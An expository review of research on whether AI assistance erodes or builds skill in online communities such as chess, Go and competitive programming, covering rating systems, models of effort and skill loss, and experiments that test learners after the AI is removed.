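# How AI Assistance Affects Skill and Expertise in Online Communities

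## How online communities build skill and what AI assistance takes over

Online communities of practice are groups of people who share an activity, such as chess, competitive programming, open-source software or fan fiction, and who get better at it largely through one another. Members compete, post work for criticism, answer beginners' questions and keep archives of old games and solutions. Few of these communities employ teachers, yet they have helped train grandmasters, professional programmers and published novelists. AI systems can now do much of the work through which members used to learn, such as finding the best move, writing the program or drafting the story. It is an open question whether this erodes members' skill or helps them build it faster. The answer also matters for overseers, the people responsible for checking, correcting or stopping an AI system's work, because they need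 enough skill to judge it.

Two chess players can use the same engine, a program that plays or analyses a board game far better than any human, in different ways. One loses a game, notes where it seemed to go wrong, and only then runs it through the engine. The decisive mistake was six moves earlier, and the player spends an evening working out why it was a mistake. The other keeps the engine open during online games and plays whatever move it recommends, which chess sites treat as cheating. The second player will win more games that night, but only the first will have practised the skills needed at next month's tournament, where the organisers lock away all phones.

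### Simplification, skill and coordination

Simplification means that AI takes over the hard steps of a task, so a person gets the result with less effort or knowledge. Skill formation means building lasting ability through practice. Simplification doesn't always harm skill formation. For example, a hobbyist game developer who lets AI write the code may spend the saved time on level design and become good at that. Simplification does harm skill formation when AI removes a step that would have taught the person something they still need.

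In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of competitive programmers, Yao (2026) distinguishes two ways of using the same AI tool. In substitute use, the AI replaces the learner's own practice. In complement use, the AI explains, hints or checks while the learner still does the practice. Yao's test is whether the learner still makes the effort that practice requires. A programmer who delegates a whole problem can still learn by taking the solution apart afterwards, so the amount of AI use does not show which kind of use is taking place. The finished work does not show it either, since both kinds lead to polished output as long as the tool is available.

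Unaided performance, meaning how well a person does without AI, separates them. It is clearest in an AI-prohibited contest, a supervised event in which competitors cannot use AI. Two famous examples in programming are the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams of three, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for individual school pupils. The rules that Yao examined do not mention AI, but they effectively prohibit it by barring personal devices and cutting contestants off from outside help. Codeforces, the largest online site for competitive programming, has forbidden AI tools during rated contests since September 2024, but it cannot verify that contestants comply, so a good result there is weaker evidence of what somebody can do alone.

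Skill loss is the decline of an ability a person already had. A programmer who debugged by hand for ten years, then delegated debugging for two and now struggles without help, has lost a skill. A student who delegated debugging from the first week never formed it. Researchers can detect loss by testing the same person before and after, but they can detect a failure to form a skill only by comparing that person with someone who practised differently. Yao uses "erosion" for the second case, meaning slower growth than practice would have produced, so people can show erosion in this sense even if they improved the whole time.

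Besides individual ability at a task, communities teach coordination skill, the ability to fit one's actions to other people's through shared plans, conventions, division of work and review. An open-source contributor needs it to split a large change into pieces that others can check, follow the project's conventions, and agree on a division of work with the maintainers, who decide what goes into the software.

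Research on Go uses similar language for an individual skill. Two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory, and fights in separate corners affect each other. For example, a stone in one corner can decide whether a chase that starts in the opposite corner ends in capture. Whole-board coordination means handling several connected fights at once. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) finds this skill in expert humans and advanced AI systems, and contrasts it with the local, close-contact fighting typical of amateurs. If professionals have improved at it by studying with AI, that doesn't show that anyone has become better at working with other people. A team could lose the habit of reviewing each other's work even as every member's individual skill improved.

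### How members become experts

The best-known account of individual training comes from the psychologist Anders Ericsson. In 1993, he, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer published a study of violinists in Berlin. They used the term "deliberate practice" for work on tasks designed to improve a particular aspect of performance. The tasks are slightly beyond the learner's current ability, and the learner gets quick feedback and can repeat them. Ordinary playing does not count. The violinists had a teacher to choose their tasks, but an online community has to provide the same conditions in other ways.

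Codeforces, a programming contest site, is one example of how online communities build skill. It has run contests several times a week since 2010. It rates problems and members on the same scale, so someone rated 1,500 can look for problems rated 1,600 or 1,700. An automatic judge tests each submitted program and returns a verdict. Practice submissions do not affect ratings, so members can fail without penalty. After a contest, the problem setters usually publish explanations of the solutions, and members read each other's code. In other communities, chess sites offer graded puzzles and archives of millions of games, stronger Go players review weaker players' games, and volunteers on writers' forums comment on drafts.

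Rankings add rivalry and help members find opponents of similar strength. Other people seem to matter a good deal to learning in software communities. Yao reviews a study by Singh and colleagues of six years of open-source records, which found that developers learn most from their peers. Yao also reviews a study by Zhang and colleagues, which followed software-design contests for 50 months and found that participants improved more when they competed against a superstar.

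In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger gave a more social account of learning, which they called legitimate peripheral participation. Newcomers start with simple, low-risk tasks that the community needs done. While doing them, they pick up its vocabulary, standards and way of organising work, and they see how experts do things. Over time they take on more central roles. In an open-source project, a newcomer may start by correcting a spelling mistake in the manual, then fix a small bug, add a feature and eventually review other people's changes. Roles such as reviewer, problem-setter and organiser also train the people who hold them. A reviewer, for example, has to work out why someone else's code fails and then persuade its author, which solitary practice, however deliberate, gives little chance to learn.

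In the deliberate practice account, AI might take over the learner's effort. It can give feedback at any hour, often better than a club-mate's, but it can also give the answer before the learner has tried. In Lave and Wenger's account, AI might take over beginners' tasks, which are easy to hand to an AI system because they are small and low-risk. A maintainer who uses an AI assistant to fix twenty minor bugs in an afternoon improves the software but leaves newcomers no minor bugs to start on. A beginner who asks a language model instead of a forum may get a faster answer, but does not meet an expert or add anything to the archive for the next person.

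Surgery offers a precedent unrelated to generative AI. According to work by Beane that Yao cites, when hospitals adopted surgical robots, the expert at the console controlled the procedure and needed trainees less. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found their own ways to learn. Members of a hobby community have more freedom than those trainees did because they can usually choose to keep practising, but they cannot control whether other members leave them anything useful to do.

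### What a rating measures

Much of the evidence on skill in games and programming contests consists of ratings, numbers that measure a player's results relative to those of other players. The standard method comes from Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master who devised it for the United States Chess Federation around 1960. Codeforces uses a modified version. The method first turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. In its common form the formula is

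E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the player's own rating minus the opponent's. After the game the player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant that sets the speed of adjustment.

Under the regulations of the International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023), a player rated 2,000 has an expected score of 0.76 against a player rated 1,800, whose expected score is 0.24. After a game, each rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected score, multiplied by a factor K, which is 20 for established adult players below 2,400. If the weaker player wins, that player gains 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points and the favourite loses 15.2. If the favourite wins, the favourite gains 20 × (1 − 0.76) = 4.8 points and the weaker player loses 4.8. Suppose they play 100 games without draws, all calculated from their starting ratings, and the favourite wins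 76. The favourite gains 76 × 4.8 = 364.8 points and loses 24 × 15.2 = 364.8, so both ratings stay the same.

Both players' ratings would also stay the same if they improved or declined by the same amount after a year with an engine, because the favourite would still win 76 games in 100. The formula uses only the difference D between their ratings. Elo (1978) states in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* that the system determines only relative ratings within a pool of players. A whole population could therefore become much better or much worse at chess without its ratings changing.

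Ratings can also move even when nobody's play has changed. Elo described one cause. Players usually enter the pool as novices with low ratings and leave years later with higher ones, taking with them points won from other players. Unless administrators add points, all ratings slowly fall, even those of players whose strength is steady. FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced one such addition, a one-time increase for every player rated between 1,000 and 2,000, which raised a rating of 1,500 to 1,700. The pool has also grown, from 592 players on FIDE's first list in 1971 to 528,064 on the December 2025 list, according to Lichess, a free chess site. Average ratings from different decades therefore describe different people rated under different rules.

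Ratings can still show whether members who practise in one way gain ground on members who practise in another, but to find out whether everyone has improved, researchers need a measure from outside the pool, which strong engines provide. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate the available moves in tournament games between opponents with nearly equal ratings, and measured how well the players chose. The games came from the late 1970s, the early 1990s and 2006 to 2009. Players with a given rating chose moves of about the same quality in all three periods, so chess ratings had inflated little or not at all. For Go, Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), compared 5.8 million moves by professionals with the moves preferred by the program KataGo.

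A player who has memorised the openings an engine rates highest will score well when measured against that engine without understanding them. Shin and colleagues therefore also looked separately at moves that differed from the engine's first choice. Programming contests allow a simpler measure, the number of problems solved from a fixed set, but the sets vary in difficulty from year to year, so Yao has to correct for that.

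### Engines and language models

Chess players got superhuman training partners on their own computers some years after a machine first beat a world champion in a match. *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of its chess computer of that name, records that the machine lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov by 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch by 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. Ordinary players could not practise with Deep Blue, a specialised machine that IBM retired after the rematch. Programs on commercially available computers drew matches with leading grandmasters in 2002 and 2003 and won decisively in 2005 and 2006, and later a mobile phone was enough.

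In Go the gap was shorter. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one in Seoul in March 2016, according to Google, which owns DeepMind. Shin and colleagues date the arrival of superhuman Go programs to the period from that match through 2017, when other programs of that strength came out. AI systems have since also reached the top of programming contests.

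A chess engine like Deep Blue works by search. It generates possible continuations from the current position, scores the positions they reach, and picks the move that leads to the best result against the opponent's best replies. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, and it scored them using features its builders had chosen. In IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov*, team member Murray Campbell attributes part of the improvement before the rematch to detecting more such patterns and assigning them values. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions from large numbers of games. Both kinds of engine give the user a move and a score, such as an advantage in hundredths of a pawn or a probability of winning. They don't explain the move in words, so players have to work out for themselves why it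 is good.

Developers train a language model on very large quantities of writing and computer code to predict what comes next, then train it further on human judgements and on tasks with checkable answers. Given a request in ordinary language, the model produces an essay, a program or an explanation piece by piece. If it has access to a computer, it can also run the program, read the error messages and try again. It is a far more flexible tutor than a game-playing engine because it can give a hint without revealing the solution and can answer follow-up questions. However, its explanations can be fluent and wrong, and a beginner will have trouble noticing the errors. Game results show whether an engine's moves were good, and tests show to a large extent whether a program works, but there is no comparable check for a short story.

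Yao contrasts coding assistants with chess computers by how each affects practice. A chess computer replaced the opponent, but the player still had to train, and the ban on computers in contests kept training separate from evaluation. A coding assistant can give working code to someone who doesn't understand the algorithm. Chess players can also use an engine in place of skill by copying its moves, but players who do this gain little, because the community considers their wins worthless and bans those it catches. A software project may well accept working code regardless of who or what wrote it, so someone who relies on an assistant can earn the same reward as a member who learned to write the code.

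## Models of practice, effort and skill loss

A programmer who earns the same reward with or without learning has less reason to practise. In 2026 several researchers built mathematical models of the consequences, some for a single learner and others for populations in which people copy one another. Few of the models are based on measurements of real communities. They are useful because they show which assumptions lead to skill loss, and therefore what researchers need to measure in experiments and platform records.

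### Skill as a product of effort

Yao writes the skill that a learner builds as

z = L(e, a),

where z is unaided skill, e is practice effort, a is AI use, and L is the rule that turns effort and AI use into skill. Yao puts three conditions on L. More effort gives more skill. AI use raises the skill gained from each unit of effort. Finally, L(0, a) = 0, so someone who makes no effort gains no skill, however much AI they use.

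A simple rule that meets these conditions is L = e(1 + a), where L is the skill reached, e is effort and a is AI use. Two invented learners, Ana and Ben, hand in the same solved problems. Ana works through most of them herself and asks the AI for hints, so her effort is 10, her AI use is 0.5, and she reaches a skill of 10 × 1.5 = 15. Ben pastes the problems into the AI and skims the answers, so his effort is 2, his AI use is 1, and he reaches 2 × 2 = 4. Only Ana would qualify for a contest without AI that requires a skill of 8.

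With the same effort but no AI, Ana would have reached 10 and Ben 2, so AI helped them both. Ben could have qualified with an effort of 4, half of what he would have needed without AI. Under this rule, AI does harm only if it lowers the effort people choose to make. At her level of AI use, Ana still gains if her effort falls from 10 to 7, but if it falls below about 6.7, she ends up with less skill than she would have had without AI.

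Yao defines substitute use as using AI with no effort and complement use as combining AI with any genuine effort. Real learners will often fall between the two, as Ben's token effort shows.

Yao argues that people make the effort to practise because contests without AI offer a prize. Practice is worthwhile if the value of the prize, multiplied by the chance of qualifying, exceeds the value people place on the effort. A student who values a place in the finals at 100 and expects a 20% chance of qualifying would accept effort valued at up to 20 on the same scale. Such contests might motivate people to practise, or they might only select people who would have practised anyway. Yao's Codeforces data fit both explanations. Organisers would raise skill by adding more contests only if contests motivate people to practise.

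*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models how AI could lower effort. In the model, output depends on the sum of the worker's effort and a joint contribution from skill and AI. Each extra unit of this total adds less output than the one before, while each unit of effort is equally burdensome, so the worker aims for a fixed total. If that total is 10, the worker supplies 6 units of effort when skill and AI contribute 4, but only 3 when better AI raises their contribution to 7. Because skill grows with effort, this drop in effort causes skill to decline. Better AI never lowers output at a given level of skill, but it can leave so many people with low skill that the population eventually produces less.

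This result depends on people avoiding effort when they can. That assumption is reasonable for many jobs but doubtful for hobbies, since many chess players enjoy calculating. Evidence that people kept up their effort as their tools improved would count against the model. Yao cites a survey of 1,943 US workers by Kim and colleagues in which some did. Workers who said that AI complemented their effort worked harder after it arrived, while those who said that it substituted for their effort did not.

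### Learning from examples

The condition L(0, a) = 0 is the most doubtful part of Yao's framework. People have always learned partly by studying others' work, and AI can produce good examples on request. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Lira and colleagues that AI can improve writing skill while reducing effort.

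Yao could answer that reading an example closely is itself effort, so e was never zero. But if effort includes everything that leads to learning, no result could contradict the condition. To test it fairly, researchers would have to define effort beforehand, for example as time spent attempting a problem before seeing a solution. They could then compare people who only read AI solutions with people who neither read nor practised. If the readers did better on a later test without AI, L(0, a) would be above zero.

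The rule could then become L = e(1 + a) + ka, where k is how much people learn from AI's work alone. With k = 2, Ben reaches 6 and still does not qualify. With k = 5, he reaches 9 and qualifies, so the contest no longer separates people who practised from people who mostly read. k probably differs between skills. A writer can borrow a way of opening a scene after reading it once, whereas a programming contestant has to find a method for an unfamiliar problem under time pressure. Yao's condition may therefore be nearly right for contests and clearly wrong for some kinds of writing.

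### Temptation and self-control

Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, show how AI could harm even someone who chooses not to use it, whereas in the models so far it can harm only its users. Their example is a junior researcher, but the same could apply to a programmer working on a hard practice problem with an assistant open in another window.

In each period the novice chooses between a short project, which pays 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long project, which pays more but a period later. The novice can do either one alone or with AI. AI makes success more likely, but only work done alone lets the novice become an expert, who always succeeds. Passing up an immediate reward takes self-control, which costs

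α(τ − r)²,

where τ is the largest immediate payoff the novice could expect from any available option, r is the expected immediate payoff of the option chosen, and α is the severity of the self-control problem.

Suppose the novice succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI, α is 1, and the long project's reward is worth 2 after allowing for the delay. Without AI, the long project is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.4² = 0.64 and the short one 0.4, so the novice chooses the long project. When AI becomes available, the largest immediate payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Doing the long project alone is now worth only 0.8 − 0.8² = 0.16, because the novice has to resist a larger immediate payoff. Doing the short project alone is worth 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.24.

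A patient novice still refuses AI in order to become an expert, but now does the short project and gets 0.24 instead of 0.64. The novice is worse off even though nobody has used the AI. Fudenberg and Levine call this "reversal". A less patient novice gives the long project to the AI, which is worth 0.96 in every period, and never becomes an expert. They call this "blowing off". If α is 1.5, an impatient novice instead abandons the long project and uses AI for the short one, which they call "discouragement".

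AI can also lead people to acquire skill they otherwise wouldn't, an effect they call "encouragement". This can happen when the chances of success stay the same but the long project's reward is 4 and α is 3.6. An expert can always earn 1 immediately, and the temptation to do so reduces the long project's value to 4 − 3.6 = 0.4, so experts take the immediate 1. A novice without AI faces less temptation and gets 1.6 − 3.6 × 0.4² = 1.02 from the long project. This is slightly more than an expert gets, so the novice chooses to stay unskilled. With AI, a novice can get at most 3.2 − 3.6 × 0.8² = 0.90 by staying unskilled, so becoming an expert is the better choice for someone patient enough. The novice gains skill but is worse off than before, because AI has made staying unskilled less rewarding.

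All the harm from unused AI in the model depends on the assumption that people find it a strain to resist options they do not take. For the novice to switch from the long project to the shorter one, that strain must also rise faster than the temptation. If it rose in proportion to the temptation, AI would add the same strain to both unaided projects and the novice would still prefer the long one. To test the model, an experiment could give two groups the same hard exercises and forbid both to use AI, but leave an assistant one click away for only one group. If both groups persisted equally long and reported equal strain, that would count against the model.

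Fudenberg and Levine also assume that experts do better without AI than with it. This no longer holds in chess, Go or programming contests unless the rules ban AI, so the model suits supervised contests and work that experts still do better than AI. They acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish an AI tutor that gives hints from one that gives answers.

### When people copy one another

Members of an online community can see how well other members do, which may lead them to adopt AI or give it up. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Frigerio, Lambiotte and colleagues, 2026) simulates populations of thousands of people who each do a task either alone or with AI. Someone working alone earns an amount equal to their skill, which is at most 1. Someone using AI earns a benefit b, minus a crowding penalty that grows as more people use AI and their work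 becomes more alike. Every so often, each person looks at someone else and is more likely to copy that person's way of working if that person earns more.

Skill rises towards 1 while a person works alone and falls towards a minimum while they use AI. People keep their current skill when they switch between the two. An expert who adopted AI last week can therefore easily go back to working alone, while someone who adopted it two years ago cannot, even though both behave the same way today. Lambiotte calls this "individual memory".

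As people rely on AI, their skill falls and they gain less from working alone, which makes AI more attractive. Crowding makes it less attractive. If skill loss has the stronger effect, the population can settle in either of two stable states, one with few AI users and high skill and the other with many AI users and low skill. In one of Frigerio and colleagues' simulations, most people adopt AI once b rises above about 0.96, but they do not return to working alone until b falls below about 0.79. Between these values, the outcome depends on the population's history.

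Lambiotte removes crowding to find out what skill loss does by itself. Experts with a skill of 1 adopt AI only if b exceeds 1, that is, if AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work. Returning to unaided work is harder, because the first person to give up AI has almost no skill, so others see poor results and have no reason to do the same. The population returns to unaided work only if people who give up AI regain enough skill before they start using it again. In Lambiotte's standard case, this requires b to fall below 0.32.

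Doubling the speed of relearning raises this threshold to 0.49, so a smaller fall in AI's benefit is enough for people to return. The speed of forgetting doesn't change either threshold, but it affects how easily a population tips into dependence when b lies between them. When b is 0.6, the tipping point is 71% of people using AI if skills fade slowly, 59% if they fade twice as fast and 48% if they fade four times as fast.

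A temporary advantage can also have permanent effects. Lambiotte raised b from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then restored it. Every simulated population returned to low AI use when the increase lasted 15 time units, but none did when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 time units is roughly four months, though Lambiotte offers this only as an illustration and did not fit the model to data.

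The ban on engines keeps b near zero in serious chess. If a community accepts AI-assisted work and AI outperforms its experts, b is above 1, and the model without crowding predicts that nearly everyone will adopt AI.

### What averages hide

Skill can be distributed very differently in two communities with the same share of AI users and the same average skill. In one comparison by Frigerio and colleagues, 40% of people use AI and average skill is 0.6 in both populations. If people switch often between working alone and using AI, most have a skill close to 0.6. If they keep the same habit for a long time, the population splits into experts and people with almost no unaided skill.

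In the model, the size of this split depends on how long people keep a habit and how fast unused skill fades. Suppose skill halves after two months without practice. If people typically keep the same habit for six months, the average gap between AI users and the rest is about two-thirds of the largest possible gap. If they keep it for a week, the average gap is about 7% of the largest possible. Researchers could check this with records of AI use and tests of unaided skill. If people who had relied on AI for years did as well unaided as similar people who had not, that would count against both population models.

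The outcome also depends on who has the skill. Lambiotte simulated several populations that started with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Populations returned to unaided work when people working without AI held most of the skill, and ended with everyone using AI when AI users held most of it. Skill held by someone working without AI had about three times as much influence on the outcome as skill held by an AI user, because others could see its results and because it was not fading. On a programming site, a few strong members who visibly work without AI may therefore do more to preserve skills than a larger number of former experts who now delegate to AI.

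In Frigerio and colleagues' model, more varied AI output makes it harder for a community to stop using AI, because it reduces the crowding that discourages AI use. In one comparison, the benefit at which people adopted AI hardly changed, from 0.96 to 0.95, but the benefit had to fall to 0.65, rather than 0.79, before they went back. If members of a fan-fiction site used a more inventive model, their stories might be less repetitive, but they might find it harder to return to unaided writing.

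Both population models assume that using AI erodes skill, but earlier tools did not always do so. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Lambiotte also tested a version in which skilled people get more out of AI. When skill contributed strongly to AI-assisted work, the range of benefits over which the outcome depends on history shrank from 0.24 to 0.05. Using AI to complement skill could therefore remove most of the risk of lock-in, even in a population where nearly everyone uses AI.

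### Whether lost skill comes back

The models disagree most about people who have lost nearly all their skill. In Lambiotte's model, and in that of Frigerio and colleagues, they relearn fastest, since the speed of learning is proportional to how much they have left to learn. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume that people need some skill in order to learn more. If everyone stops delegating, skill H grows at a rate of

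α(H + 0.01)(1 − H),

where α here is the speed of learning. Someone at zero learns at only 1% of α, while someone with half of full skill learns at about 25% of α. Park and colleagues conclude that recovery from near zero is so slow that dependence is practically irreversible, and put the time it takes at around 100/α.

Park and colleagues' equation gives a much shorter recovery time if people stop delegating. It assumes that learning speeds up as skill returns, and a person starting from zero reaches half of full skill after about 4.6/α. In the other two models, the same recovery takes about 0.7 divided by the speed of learning. The assumption therefore makes recovery six or seven times slower. This is a serious delay, but the loss would be permanent only if people went on delegating.

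Their evidence for a sudden collapse is also weak. They fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. Nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, and many other things affect school results. They also fitted the model to studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots, but in each case they adjusted one number to match one result, so a match was almost guaranteed. In their simulations, doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more skill than the baseline. This suggests a policy worth trying, but the benefit has only been simulated.

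Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, puts more weight on what people learned before they had the tool. Someone who never learned the skill becomes dependent on the tool when its availability reaches about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a well-trained person does not become dependent until about 0.87. Of two people with the same access today, one can therefore become dependent while the other does not. Prior training protects people only if the tool is transparent, meaning that they can work out how it reaches its results. A map is transparent, but satellite navigation is not. Researchers would need to measure transparency before anyone starts learning, since otherwise they could explain any good result by calling the tool transparent.

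Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect. He proposes testing the idea directly by making a tool more available to a group of people and then less available again. If their unaided skill recovered as soon as availability returned to its earlier level, the idea that past availability keeps people in one of the states would be wrong. Nobody has yet followed AI users long enough to know. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes irreversible decline caused by AI as a modelling hypothesis and an open question.

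In both population models, other people affect whether someone uses AI but not how fast they learn, so the models leave out the help that members of online communities give one another. Fudenberg and Levine cite a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which AI reduces individual learning effort and so erodes the knowledge that people produce together. If experienced members leave or stop helping, the remaining members will probably relearn more slowly. In Lambiotte's model, slower relearning makes a return to unaided work less likely.

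## Experiments that test learners after the AI is taken away

Models of skill loss depend on assumptions about how people respond to AI, such as how much less they practise and how much they learn from easier practice. Experiments can measure both over short periods. Researchers randomly assign learners to practise with AI, without it, or with different kinds of help, then give everyone the same test without AI.

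In an experiment in Turkish high schools, students who practised mathematics with AI did better during practice but no better on a later exam without it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, compared students using an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, students using a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld solutions, and a control group without AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam, so the hints prevented the harm but did not increase learning.

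### Chess players with a help button

Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani also worked with Stefanos Poulidis on a longer experiment in chess clubs, reported in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). They recruited 216 club members who had trained for at least a year, about half aged 18 or younger. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that players received $10 for taking part and could earn up to $150 in bonuses, and that their coaches reminded them to practise.

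The players trained for 12 weeks, alongside their usual coaching, on an app where they played against an engine matched to their level. At critical moments, the app alerted them to an important opportunity without revealing the move. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed and explained the one they had missed. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's own page, the two randomly assigned groups differed only in that one could also press a button at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

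Players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%, Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The researchers tested both groups without AI help, and the app included test games and quizzes. The difference remained when they tested the players again some weeks after training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Neither INSEAD Knowledge nor the project's page gives the scale behind the percentages, so readers cannot convert them into rating points or directly compare them with percentages from other experiments.

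Both groups had AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the button left players worse off than having no AI. As Glessmer notes, the researchers also looked at players outside the study who had no access to the app, and both groups in the study improved more than they did. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned those players to go without the app, and those players also missed the extra games, payments and reminders. Any of these differences could explain why they improved less.

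Players who had the button asked for help about 5 times a game in the first week and 11 times a game in the last, or once every three to four moves. They also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%, and that drop is less than half of the difference between the groups. The rest presumably came from what players did during the games. Players with the button did better in training games at first, but by the end the others had caught up without its help.

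Asking for help did the most harm in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability, and made little difference in very easy or extremely hard ones. Players chose when to ask for help, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, but it fits Ericsson's account of deliberate practice. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study were harmed less, but stronger players were harmed as much as weaker ones.

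The players knew that the button was bad for them. One said that using it "won't win me games against humans later on". When the researchers asked players with the button which version they would choose for future training, 40% chose one with no tips, more than chose any other version. Fudenberg and Levine's model of temptation predicts this kind of choice, but some of the players may simply have found the tips annoying.

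### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and instructions to finish as fast as possible. Half had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions, and the other half had no AI. All 52 then took a quiz, without AI, on understanding Trio's concepts, reading code that used it and finding errors.

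The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference, although it is nearer 15%. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's d), so an average member of the AI group did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the group without AI. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about 1% of such experiments (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

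The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. In an earlier pilot, AI users were faster because many people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then gave everyone syntax hints, and the advantage largely disappeared. The assistant also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and today's coding agents would probably save more time because they can complete tasks like these from a single request. Shen and Tamkin expect these agents to reduce learning even more, because users no longer have to work out what to ask.

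Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of 25 of the 26 AI users and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
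| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The 12 people who asked for explanations throughout averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. This does not show that asking for explanations protected anyone's learning, because people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who found Trio easy may have needed to ask only about concepts, while someone else may have handed over the work because they were struggling. The groups are also small. If one of the two people who averaged 86% had scored 40 percentage points lower, the first group's average would have been 66%. To find out whether explanations help, researchers would need to randomly assign people to receive either code or explanations.

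About 35% of the no-AI group in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot used AI anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Online experiments that only ask people not to use AI may include many who do.

### Giving up sooner

The chess players with the button played fewer games, which suggests that AI could also affect how long people keep trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three online experiments with 1,222 people (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions and would give one if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and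 skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Part of this difference came from how participants were excluded, a flaw that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They removed people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could still pass by using the AI's answers. As a result, the control group shrank from 163 people to 120 and the AI group only from 191 to 185, which left more weak solvers in the AI group.

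The second experiment corrected this by testing people before giving them access to the AI. The gap in problems solved narrowed, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found larger effects. The AI group solved 76% of the final questions, against 89% for the control group, and skipped 8%, against 1%. The evidence is therefore fairly consistent that AI lowers unaided performance, but mixed on whether it makes people give up.

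Glessmer objects that the participants had little reason to persist. They received the same payment however well they did, so it made sense to finish quickly. They might well also have been annoyed at losing a tool they had just been encouraged to use. This is a good reason to doubt that skipping a fraction problem predicts whether someone will give up a hobby. But chess players who train for months want to improve, and they also practiced less when they had the button.

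In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, which is 12 percentage points more than the control group. Both had practised without help, so AI can hardly have caused this difference. People who ignore an available assistant are probably more capable or more interested than average, and the same may be true of people who ask only for hints. The groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems, so it could not have detected small differences in ability.

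In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) paid 124 participants for correct answers to puzzles that involved putting six objects in order from clues. During a 20-minute practice phase, one group had no AI, and two groups could ask an AI for the position of an object. Each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other, while a solved puzzle earned 1 point. The group with the smaller deduction asked for help about twice as often.

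After practice, people who had worked without AI correctly placed 1.95 more objects per minute than before, compared with 1.66 more for those who had used expensive AI and 1.32 more for those who had used cheap AI. This order would be expected if AI reduced learning, but the differences were not statistically significant. All three groups ended up about equally accurate, though people who had practiced with cheap AI took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had practiced without AI.

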